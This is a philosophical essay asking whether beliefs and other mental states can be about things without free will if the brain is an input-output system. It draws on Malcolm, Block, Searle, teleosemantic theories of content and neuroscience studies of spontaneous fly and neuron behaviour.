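# Whether Mental States Need Free Will to Be Intentional if the Brain Is an Input-Output System

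## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Beliefs, desires and perceptions are about things. A belief can be about the weather, and a desire can be about lunch. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, and they have long disagreed over how a physical organ such as the brain could have it. Some people argue that the brain could not have it if all it does is turn inputs into outputs. They reason that a person with such a brain would have no free will, and that without free will no one has real beliefs, desires or thoughts about anything.

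A woman sees rain through the window, believes that it is raining and takes an umbrella. A neuroscientist with far better instruments than today's could trace every step. Light strikes the retina, signals travel to the visual parts of the brain, activity spreads to the parts that prepare movement, and nerve impulses make the hand close around the handle. Each stage causes the next, and the neuroscientist can describe the whole process without using the word "belief".

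That alone does not show that the woman had no belief, since one event can have many descriptions. Gallagher, in *Intentionality and Intentional Action*, imagines walking down a hill to help the victim of a car crash, and lists five descriptions of the walk, from "I am activating my neurons", through moving legs and crossing a field, to "I am going to offer some help". Gallagher allows that, in some sense, the walker is doing all five. The dispute is over whether a complete account in terms of neurons leaves room for one in terms of beliefs and choices.

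### Three meanings of "intentional"

The word "intentional" causes much of the trouble, because philosophers use it for aboutness and everyone else uses it for doing things on purpose.

In this argument, a mental state is intentional if it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of mental states to represent or stand for things and states of affairs. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that every mental phenomenon has an object (in love someone loves something, in judgment someone affirms or denies something) and that nothing physical is like this. The object need not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar if he had not existed, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he is fictional. Likewise, someone who mistakes spray from a neighbour's hose for rain believes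 that it is raining when it is not.

If someone believes that it is raining, the content of her belief is "that it is raining". She could also hope or fear that it is raining, and those states would have the same content. Her belief is true or false depending on its content and the weather.

Some things have content only because people give it to them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts someone who sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" with a thermometer that displays 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is at 15°C, the thermometer is broken but not mistaken, because the number is about temperature only for the people who read it. The person's thought has original intentionality (Keshet calls it "intrinsic"), and the reading has derived intentionality. The argument concerns original intentionality, but without it there would be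 no derived intentionality either, because nobody could give things content.

Philosophers also call an action intentional when someone does it on purpose, as when the woman takes the umbrella. Her belief that it is raining is intentional only in the sense that it is about something, because she did not form it on purpose. She formed it when she looked and saw the rain.

An intention, by contrast, is a particular kind of mental state, such as her plan to carry the umbrella to work. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped the modern discussion, begins by dividing the subject into three: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention in acting. One can occur without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) retells Anscombe's case of a man paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, who learns that the water is poisonous and carries on. According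 to the entry, he poisons the people inside intentionally, though he neither intends nor wants their deaths.

Intentions, like beliefs and hopes, are about something, so they also have intentionality, which makes the senses of "intentional" easy to mix up. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett capitalised the word, using "Intentional" for anything whose behaviour people can explain by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

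### Input-output systems, determinism and free will

An input-output system is one whose current input and current state together determine its output and its next state. In a vending machine, for example, the same coin produces a drink or nothing, depending on how much credit the machine already holds. In symbols, if the state is *s* and the input is *x*, one function gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *x*), and another gives the output, *g*(*s*, *x*). The definition also covers systems with some randomness, provided that *s* and *x* determine the probabilities of each output and next state.

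Determinism is a claim about the whole world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines it, a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every later truth. If the world were returned to exactly the state it was in before the woman looked out of the window, and the laws stayed the same, she would take the umbrella again. This does not mean that anyone could have predicted it. A brain also doesn't have to be deterministic to be an input-output system, since a brain that worked partly at random would still qualify.

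Free will is harder to define, and that same entry doesn't try because nearly any definition would be contested. A common starting point is control, which a review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes in terms of what is "up to us". When we decide to pick up a cup of coffee, for example, we may believe without reflection that the decision was up to us. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires that we could really have left the cup alone.

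There are three main positions on how the two fit together. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces the view back to the Stoic Chrysippus, who thought that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choices, grounded in how you see your options, even if earlier causes settled those choices. The woman took the umbrella because she saw rain and wanted to stay dry, and for a compatibilist that may be freedom enough. Incompatibilists think that determinism would rule free will out. Among them, hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that she was not free, while libertarians insist that she was free and conclude that determinism is false. (Political libertarianism is unrelated.)

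### The argument from free will

With these terms the first version of the argument takes four steps.

1. The brain's input and previous state together fix its output and next state.
2. If so, the brain's owner has no free will.
3. A mental state is intentional only if its owner has free will.
4. So no human mental state is intentional.

"Intentional" here has to mean "about something". If steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 follows, and the woman has no belief about rain.

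Step 2 has two familiar defenses, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents as arguments about determinism. The first is that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise, but given the woman's state and the sight of rain, only one output was possible. The second is that she was not the ultimate source of her action, because her state that morning came from earlier states and inputs, and this chain goes back to conditions before her birth that were sufficient for her taking the umbrella.

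Randomness in the brain would weaken the point about alternatives, since more than one output would be possible. It is much less clear that randomness would make the woman the author of what she does. Keshet writes of language models, the programs behind chatbots, that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", and the same worry applies to a neuron that fires by chance. Compatibilists reject step 2 whether or not there is chance in the brain, and anyone who agrees with them can reject the argument at that step.

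Step 3, the more unusual premise, is that a mental state is about something only if its owner has free will. It can seem more plausible than it should because "intentional" has two senses. An intentional action is one done on purpose, which seems to involve choosing, while a belief is intentional in the sense that it is about something. People who find step 3 obvious tend to mix up these senses and infer that beliefs involve choosing too. Step 3 may be true, but in these plain words it no longer sounds like a truism, and it needs an argument.

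Even acting on purpose may not require acting freely. According to one Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers think we can easily conceive of acts of will that are not free. Almost nobody doubts that people will to do things, but philosophers still dispute whether they do so freely. A heavy smoker who lights another cigarette does it on purpose, but we can still ask how free the smoker is.

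According to step 3, beliefs require free will. This is easy to confuse with the converse, that free will requires beliefs, which has many more defenders. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will: the creature acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative courses of action, and its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Keshet's argument about language models also makes free will depend on intentionality. Keshet holds that these programs are probabilistic input-output mappings whose apparent intentionality is only derived, and that they therefore lack the free will that matters for moral responsibility, because it requires original intentionality.

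The difference matters because the converse, that free will requires beliefs, does not support the argument. Flying a plane requires eyesight, but losing her licence does not make a pilot blind. In the same way, showing that people lack free will would not establish whether they have beliefs. Keshet does not treat being a physical system as a bar to original intentionality or make free will depend on indeterminism, so that argument does not count against the umbrella-taker's beliefs.

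### Two readings of step 3

Step 3 does not specify when or where the free will has to occur. On the local reading, each mental state must be freely formed, so the woman's belief that it is raining counts as a belief only if she was free in coming to hold it. On the global reading, the creature need only have free will somewhere in its life, so she can have the belief even if she could not help forming it.

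The local reading faces a problem because most perception is not up to us. In Gallagher's example, something moves in the grass, and a person walking down a hill jumps away before knowing why. About two seconds after the movement, the walker recognises a harmless snake, and about a second after that decides to ignore it and go on. Gallagher uses the example to defend free will, locating it in the longer stretch of deliberation. But the recognition already has content ("that is a harmless snake") before the decision, and it helps to guide that decision. If the walker had to choose the recognition freely before it could be about a snake, the walker would have to choose without having anything to go on.

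Recognising a snake involuntarily is not a counterexample to the global reading, because the walker does choose other things. A counterexample would have to be a creature that has beliefs but never has free will, and whether human beings are such creatures is part of the dispute. The reading also gets some support from List, who argues that when social scientists explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, they already treat people as agents who choose between options.

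A defender of the argument needs only the global reading. If the brain is an input-output system, it is one throughout its owner's life, so step 2, if true, rules out free will for that whole life. Step 4 then follows from the global reading without the local one. Examples of unchosen perceptions and beliefs therefore cannot defeat the argument by themselves. They only force its defender to rely on the global reading, which is the weaker and more plausible premise. That reading still needs a reason why aboutness should depend on a capacity for free choice, and the leading theories of content do not obviously supply one.

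### The argument from physical causes

The second version does not mention free will. It starts from what the neuroscientist found.

(A) Physical causes suffice for everything that the brain does.

(B) So the mind never acts on the brain.

(C) So there are no real beliefs or intentions at work in anyone's behaviour.

The step from A to B relies on the exclusion argument, which holds that if a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, a separate mental cause has no role in producing it. The step from B to C needs another premise, because one could accept B and still think that beliefs exist as by-products of the brain that cause nothing. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, the woman does believe that it is raining, but her belief plays no part in her taking the umbrella.

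In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagined a complete neuroscience that could explain every bodily movement not caused by outside forces. Its laws would specify which movement a creature makes, given its bodily structure and the state of its nervous system, and would not mention desires or purposes. In Malcolm's example, a man climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. Malcolm argued that if the states of the man's nervous system were sufficient for each movement, he would have climbed the ladder in the same way without wanting his hat, so his wanting it explains nothing. By the same reasoning, a woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining would have taken it without that belief.

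This holds only if the wish could be removed while the neurons stayed the same. Someone who thinks the wish is itself a state of the neurons will deny that this is possible. Malcolm considered this reply and rejected it.

Malcolm then argued that if a man wants his hat and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb unless something interferes, such as a fear of heights or the lack of a ladder. He thought this was true because of what "want" and "believe" mean, so neuroscientists could not refute it. They could at most discover that it never applies to anyone. If wants and beliefs never affect behaviour, then either something interferes every time or nobody has wants and beliefs. Malcolm dismissed the first option because people are not always prevented from doing what they want. He concluded that if the imagined neuroscience is true, no one has intentions, desires or beliefs.

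Someone who rejects step 3 would still have to answer this second argument. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he did not believe he had proved its crucial point, that the same movements cannot have both a complete neural explanation and a complete explanation by purposes. He hoped the paper would provoke someone into a convincing defence of the view that they can.

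## Is the brain an input-output system?

Step 1 of the argument from free will is that the brain's input and previous state together fix its output and next state. People who accept or reject this claim often interpret it differently. Some take it to mean only that the brain follows laws, or laws plus chance. Others take it to mean that the brain is idle until something outside it triggers activity, which is much easier to test.

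### A two-state example

A device that answers a door could have two states, labeled "calm" and "wary", and two inputs, a knock and silence. The functions *f* (next state) and *g* (output) would then fit in a small table.

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | knock | opens the door | wary |
| calm | silence | nothing | calm |
| wary | knock | asks who is there | wary |
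| wary | silence | nothing | calm |

If the device starts in the calm state and receives a knock, another knock, a silence and a third knock, it opens the door, asks who is there, does nothing, and opens the door again. The knocks were identical but the outputs differed, so the input alone does not determine the output. The table determines every response, but someone who recorded only the knocks and replies might think the device behaves at random.

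The philosopher Ned Block relied on the same distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the idea that intelligence is just a matter of how one would behave. A disposition to behave, Block wrote, is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "if this input, then that output". To describe a capacity, the if-clause must also include internal states. A paralysed woman has no disposition to answer questions, but she still has the capacity, because she would answer if her muscles worked.

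### Almost everything fits

A pond is an input-output system in the formal sense. Its state is the position and motion of all its water, and its input is whatever falls in. Any deterministic process fits this description if we include in its state everything needed to determine what happens next, including facts about the past. Chance processes fit too. A radioactive atom, for example, has a certain probability of decaying in the next hour whatever happens around it.

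The definition excludes only events that have neither a sufficient cause nor a definite probability. Some defenders of free will may want to count human choices among these events, but it is hard to see how a brain recording could distinguish such a choice from one whose probability is unknown.

Step 1 is therefore very plausible if we read it in the formal sense and allow probabilities, but that is because anything whose behavior follows laws or probabilities is an input-output system in this sense. If being such a system rules out belief, it rules out belief for all of these things, and no discovery about neurons strengthens the argument.

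### Block's lookup table

Block's best-known example shows how much two input-output systems can differ inside. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible strings of exactly 20 words, most of them gibberish. Block used an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of that length, supposed (arbitrarily, as Block admitted) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, which is a finite number, though larger than the number of particles in the universe.

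Block then imagined programmers who write down every possible hour of typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Such a machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block concluded that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand.

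In the notation of *f* and *g*, the machine's state is the conversation so far, *f* adds the latest remark, and *g* looks up the reply. Aunt Bertha also has a state and receives the same remarks. The two could give the same replies, even though she remembers, reasons and gets annoyed while the machine compares strings.

One objection to Block's example is that nobody could build the table. Block replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was targeting a claim about what intelligence is. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If Ben-Yami is right, the example does not prove what Block wanted. But we don't need the example to show that two systems can compute the same function in different ways. One calculator can multiply by looking up stored products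 and another by repeated addition.

The lookup table is an input-output system without thoughts, but this doesn't show that no input-output system has thoughts. Block rejected a similar inference. Block thought that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. Block also saw a "vast gap" between the claim that people are more mechanical than they like to think and the claim that they are lookup tables.

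### Brains that act without a stimulus

*Moving and sensing without input and output*, a paper on how nervous systems evolved, separates the loose use of input-output vocabulary from the more specific claim that the brain merely reacts. On this view, sense organs take in information, the nervous system processes it, and the result directs the muscles. According to the paper, researchers accept this view so widely that they usually leave it implicit.

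Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, used fruit flies to test whether the brain is an input-output system. They glued each fly to a small hook and let it fly on the spot inside an evenly lit white cylinder for 30 minutes, while a meter recorded its attempts to turn. The surroundings never changed for one group of 13 flies. Two comparison groups of 13 could steer a pattern on the wall, which was a single stripe for one group and a uniform texture for the other.

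The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sudden turns, with more long gaps between them than simple random noise would produce. A more elaborate random process, in which the rate of turning itself drifts at random, also failed to match the record, because the order of the gaps mattered only in the flies. Nonlinear forecasting models predicted the turning record better than linear ones. The researchers concluded that a mechanism inside the brain starts the turns and works in an unstable regime where tiny differences grow quickly. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a reanalysis of the same data with different measures, also found low randomness.

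Maye and colleagues presented this as evidence that flies are more than input-output machines, which is fair if the phrase means machines that only respond to stimuli. But they also stressed that the process behind the turns may be deterministic. A fly still fits the formal definition of an input-output system if its state changes under constant input and sometimes produces a turn.

Variable behaviour also has an evolutionary rationale. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, Brembs (2010) describes a fish that reflexively darts away from disturbances in the water. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex with the rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches avoid this kind of trap by fleeing at angles that a predator can't predict precisely. Brembs also reports that silencing certain neurons deep in the fly's brain removed a characteristic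 pattern from its walking, which suggests that specific circuits produce the variability.

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki is well known for making a similar case about mammals. He proposes studying the brain "from inside out", starting from the activity it generates by itself and asking how the senses modify that activity. *Autogenous cerebral processes*, a review with a similar view, notes that neurons' activity keeps varying without external input, and that until fairly recently researchers classified this activity as "noise".

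### How much of the variation is noise?

Neurons can respond differently to repetitions of the same stimulus. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* reports recordings from 154 neurons in 14 anaesthetised cats that were repeatedly shown short films of natural scenes. Some neurons responded in much the same way each time, while others varied greatly. This looks like evidence against step 1, at least in its deterministic form.

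Brette points out in *Philosophy of the Spike* that when physiologists speak of "the same" neuron, they mean the same piece of anatomy, and its state is practically never the same twice. An experimenter who shows the same film again can't return the brain to its earlier state.

Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, tried to measure how much the state contributes. They analysed recordings from 25 mice that repeatedly watched the same 30-second film, with about 300 neurons per mouse across six visual areas. They used the rhythms of the brain's electrical activity to identify three states, each lasting about a second and a half on average. One state was associated with running, wider pupils and more movement generally. The influence of the film, the animal's movements and the brain's internal activity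 on a neuron varied in strength within seconds.

Variation that none of these factors accounts for could come from chance or from some unmeasured part of the state. Other results suggest that at least some supposed noise is not chance. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports that, in ten larvae, the largest patterns of supposed noise varied with how vigorously the fish was moving its tail. *Where's the Noise?* describes a simulated network with no randomness that still reproduced key features of the variability seen in cortex. Variability is therefore poor evidence of noise, though a simulation cannot show that real brains are free of it.

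### Does quantum chance reach the neurons?

Standard quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, so chance at the microscopic scale might affect the brain. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a possible route. An electron absorbs a photon, which slightly shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores whose opening makes a neuron fire. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn. Aaronson also asks whether the apparent randomness of these channels is quantum or only reflects our ignorance of classical details.

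When a neuron is close to its firing threshold of about −55 millivolts, a single ion channel may affect whether it fires. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) estimates that thousands of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons may be in this position in any given millisecond.

In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) reject determinism, but they find little evidence that single quantum events can generally influence a neuron, and no evidence that mammalian decisions generally depend on single firings of single neurons. Nervous systems tend to be insensitive to such details.

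Potter and colleagues' own case against determinism relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow into large ones. When the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with some decimal places cut off, it followed the earlier run for a while and then diverged completely. Potter and colleagues argue that real physical quantities do not have infinitely many decimal places, because a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. If so, the present state of a chaotic system, such as a brain, leaves more than one future open.

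This is an interesting argument, but no one has measured the missing decimal places, and the conclusion is no stronger than the premise about information. They also dismiss deterministic versions of quantum mechanics too quickly, saying that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, meaning unobserved facts that would fix each outcome. The theorem rules out only local hidden variables, and the physicist David Bohm's deterministic theory uses non-local ones. So whether brains are strictly deterministic remains open. Brembs similarly concluded that quantum randomness must make some contribution to behaviour, but that there were not enough data to say how much.

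Indeterminism matters less for step 1 than one might expect. Potter and colleagues themselves say that the present constrains the near future with certain probabilities, and the formal definition of an input-output system allows for that.

### Why chance would not help

Even if chance gives the umbrella-taker alternatives, it does not make her choice her own. Brembs, who wants to keep a notion of free will, writes that pure quantum chance "is not what anyone would call 'freedom'", because we want our actions to happen for our reasons. In *Can physics and neuroscience allow for free will?*, Liljenström (2025) reports the philosopher Jenann Ismael's similar view that quantum indeterminism doesn't let us control our actions. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) observes that random changes to a logic circuit may simply wreck the algorithm.

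Defenders of free will can draw on biological evidence that animals control how much their behaviour varies. Brembs describes experiments in which a heat beam comes on whenever a tethered fly turns left. The fly learns to stop turning left, so it can narrow its range of behaviour when there is a reason to. Potter and colleagues would likewise ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from. Because that question is about how the system works, a compatibilist can ask it about a deterministic brain too.

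Randomness does even less to make a state be about something. Block's machine already picks its replies at random from the suitable ones, and this does not make it understand them. Random jitter in a thermometer's reading does not make the reading about the temperature in its own right. If random firing sometimes made the woman believe that it was raining on dry days, her beliefs would be a worse guide to the weather and would gain no content. Anyone who thinks that a belief loses its content when its causes are lawful needs to explain how random causes would restore it.

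### Speech that fits without being caused

A much older argument that human beings, unlike machines, don't fit the input-output picture starts from ordinary conversation. In 1637 Descartes accepted that a machine might utter words, even in response to things that act on it, but he denied that it could arrange them in varied ways to answer whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He took this ability as a sign of an immaterial mind.

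Noam Chomsky accepted the observation that circumstances do not determine what a person says, but he did not attribute this to a soul. In 1959 he reviewed the work of B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist psychologist who treated utterances as responses controlled by stimuli. Chomsky objected that we can identify the supposed stimulus only after hearing what the person says. Someone looking at the rain might say that the roof needs mending, or that they feel sorry for a friend who is getting married outdoors, or say nothing. Any of these would be sensible, and the rain does not determine which one happens.

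Carchidi restates the argument in *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) by separating productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to build endless new sentences from a finite stock of parts, and a computing machine can have it. Creativity in this sense is using that ability in ways that no identifiable stimulus determines but that other people still find appropriate. Carchidi contrasts people with language models, which produce output when they receive input and whose behaviour we can trace to that input. On this account, even agents that carry out long tasks by themselves serve goals that someone gave them. People, in the phrase Carchidi takes from Chomsky, are inclined to speak as they do but not compelled.

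The philosopher Georges Rey replies that what people say is as "compelled" as the states of any machine. A related reply is that speech has causes, but they are too many and too tangled to isolate. Carchidi answers that complexity might explain why speech is hard to predict, but not why it is so regularly appropriate.

That is a real gap in our understanding, but it is not much of an argument against step 1. Skinner tried to connect utterances to stimuli while leaving out the speaker's internal state, and Chomsky's objection defeats that project. The formal definition includes the internal state, and the woman's state includes everything she knows about her roof and her friend. Freedom from stimuli can't by itself be the mark of a mind either, since the fly in the blank cylinder has it. That leaves the appropriateness, and the fact that no one has yet explained how a brain state could account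 for it doesn't show that none could. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* does not claim to show that none could, and allows that a scientific explanation of ordinary speech is possible.

### "Just a function"

The argument that the brain has no thoughts because it is only an input-output system closely resembles one made about language models. Critics often dismiss these programs as "just" function approximators or "just" next-token predictors, trained to guess the next fragment of text. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people who say this often fail to state which capacity the programs lack. The dismissal also assumes that a system with a simple training goal must itself be simple. By that reasoning, they point out, human beings are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors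 for leaving descendants.

Hussain and colleagues do not conclude that language models think. They also exempt critics who name something the models lack, such as those who argue that grasping the form of language does not amount to grasping its meaning.

The same complaint applies to "the brain is just an input-output system." That description fits ponds, lookup tables and door-answering devices as well as people, so we can't use it alone to tell which of them have beliefs. The full argument from free will is better than the slogan because it names a missing capacity, free will. If the argument works, it is because step 3 makes aboutness depend on free will.

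## Can a mental state be about something without being freely chosen?

If aboutness depends on free will, free will should be part of the explanation of how mental states get their content. Philosophers have developed several rival accounts of how this happens since the 1970s, and none of the main ones includes free will among its conditions. This counts somewhat against step 3 but doesn't refute it, because none of the accounts is generally accepted.

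The simplest theory, that a mental state is about whatever causes it, has trouble accounting for mistakes. In its crude form, a state means that a cat is present if and only if a cat causes every occurrence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example in which a small fox makes Joan believe that there is a cat. On the crude theory, her state can't mean "cat", because a fox has just caused it. It must mean something like "cat or small fox", which makes her belief true, and the same reasoning would make every mistaken belief true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and in more careful accounts they try to allow for error without assuming the content they are trying to explain.

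### Functions, and what the frog sees

Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. Indication can't be false, because if C does not obtain then nothing has indicated it. Dretske therefore proposed that R represents C if R has the *function* of indicating C. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none, and in the same way a state can represent C when C is absent. The state gets its function from natural selection or from learning, such as conditioning.

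Dretske tested this on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths, which looks like a natural case of error. But if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the bacteria have made no mistake. Dretske replied at first that a creature can represent the more distant thing, here the oxygen-free sediment, only if it can learn new ways to detect it. That seems to rule out content in innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

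Ruth Millikan focuses more on what uses the signal. On her account, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. The representation's content is the state of affairs it had to match for consumers to do their job in the usual way, on the past occasions that explain why such consumers survived. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so the splash means danger at that place and time. It can mean this even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes were accurate. *Teleosemantics (2016)* gives a similar analysis of monkeys' alarm calls.

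The most discussed case is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Some state of its visual system triggers the flick, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents. Millikan holds that it represents frog food, because catching food kept ancestral frogs alive. Karen Neander objected that the frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. She holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving. Manolo Martínez argues that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which is roughly a fly. The three accounts disagree about when the frog makes a mistake.

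| What the state represents | Proposed by | Frog snaps at a rolling pellet | Frog snaps at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | mistaken | correct |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | correct | correct |
| A fly | Martínez | mistaken | mistaken |

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that no one has given a convincing account of what a frog's visual state is about when the frog snaps at a fly. The disagreement is about natural selection and the frog's eyes, and nobody suggests settling it by finding out whether the frog could have chosen not to snap.

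A different objection applies to any account that relies on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles creates an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and talks philosophy. But neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain, so on these accounts its states have no functions and therefore no content. Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, because having content depends on history, much as being someone's offspring does. Other philosophers define functions without reference to the past. On either reply, if Swampman has no beliefs, it is because he lacks a history, and free will would not give him any.

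### Laws and predictions

Jerry Fodor tried to do without functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reduces the proposal to three conditions. A symbol "X" in the brain means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of what came first.

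Suppose a fox at dusk triggers someone's "dog" symbol, but only because dogs trigger that symbol and the fox looks like a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the symbol, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped, perhaps because the person's eyesight improved. The symbol therefore means "dog", and the person has mistaken the fox for a dog.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food. The second condition faces a more serious difficulty, because a microelectrode could set off the same neurons whether or not dogs ever did. Critics also ask why a fox's power to excite certain neurons should depend on a dog's power to do so, if their firing does not already mean "dog".

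Fodor's first condition requires a law that connects things in the world to brain states, and for Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if that condition has a probability of one given the state. People who accept step 1 find the brain's lawful dependence on its input threatening, yet these accounts use that dependence to explain content. If a brain's states did not depend on its surroundings, it would be harder to see how they could be about those surroundings.

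Dennett's account starts from the ways we predict what a system will do. We can predict a device's behaviour from its physical parts and the laws of physics. We can also predict it from the device's design, as when we expect a smoke alarm to sound without knowing what is inside it. Finally, we can adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we can often predict a chess computer's next move by looking for the best one. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in a wide range of situations.

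A fully determined system can meet Dennett's condition, and the chess computer very nearly does. (List uses the same intentional stance to defend free will.) The usual objection is that the condition is too easy to meet. A thermostat seems to "believe" that the room is cold and to "want" it warmer, and Block's lookup table would meet the condition in conversation. Dennett can reply that treating the thermostat as a believer adds almost nothing, since a description of its design predicts everything it does. That reply doesn't work for the lookup table, because nobody could predict its behavior by reading it.

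### The Chinese room

A well-known argument seems to show that machines can't have thoughts about anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape and specify which ones to hand back in response to others. Without Searle's knowledge, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols that come back answers. Eventually the answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that Searle lacked, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

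Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, but Searle thought this would only add more meaningless symbols. A third proposal was a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man turning valves in a network of water pipes connected in the same pattern, and denied that the man or the pipes would understand anything. Many philosophers are unconvinced, especially by his answer about memorising the rules, because they think a system inside a man's head might understand something that he doesn't.

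Searle's argument targets the claim that a program, defined only by how it manipulates symbols, is sufficient for understanding. Even if it succeeds, it is not an argument from determinism. Searle thought that a machine could think, since "we are precisely such machines," and allowed that brains carry out any number of computer programs. What matters on this view is that the brain's biology can produce thoughts, much as a plant's biology can produce sugar.

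The man in the room also has as much free will as anyone. He could tear up the rulebook, and he would still understand no Chinese. He understands questions in English, and he is no freer when he answers those, so free will can't explain the difference. This doesn't refute step 3, because step 3 is only the claim that free will is necessary for aboutness, not that it is sufficient. But it does mean that the Chinese room doesn't support step 3.

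Searle held that a thing can have intentionality only if it has causal powers equal to the brain's powers to produce it. He thought that Martians with a different chemistry might meet this condition, and that whether they do is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can take place without chlorophyll. The weakness of this account is that it does not identify the relevant powers, so we cannot use it to test whether a Martian has intentionality. But nothing in the comparison suggests that the powers must include free will, since photosynthesis does not require it.

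### Content from experience

Other philosophers think that original content comes from conscious experience. They typically hold that a conscious state has content because of what it is like to be in it, and that unconscious states have content only through their connections to conscious ones. In an experience of red, for example, something seems to be red, so the experience is already about something. On this account, Swampman may have thoughts from the start. If his experience depends only on the present state of his brain, and Davidson was conscious when the copy appeared, then Swampman is conscious too.

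Unconscious states are the standard difficulty for the view that experience makes mental states about things. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and it is not obvious which experience makes her belief about Paris. Even so, this view does not require free will either. Some experiences include a feeling of choosing, but the experience of seeing a red wall need not.

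### Could free will be the missing ingredient?

Since all these accounts face serious objections, a defender of step 3 could say that they fail because they leave out free will. This reply works only if adding free will would solve at least some of their problems. Suppose the frog had free will and could decide to hold back its tongue. We would still not know whether it was holding back from a fly, from food or from something small, dark and moving.

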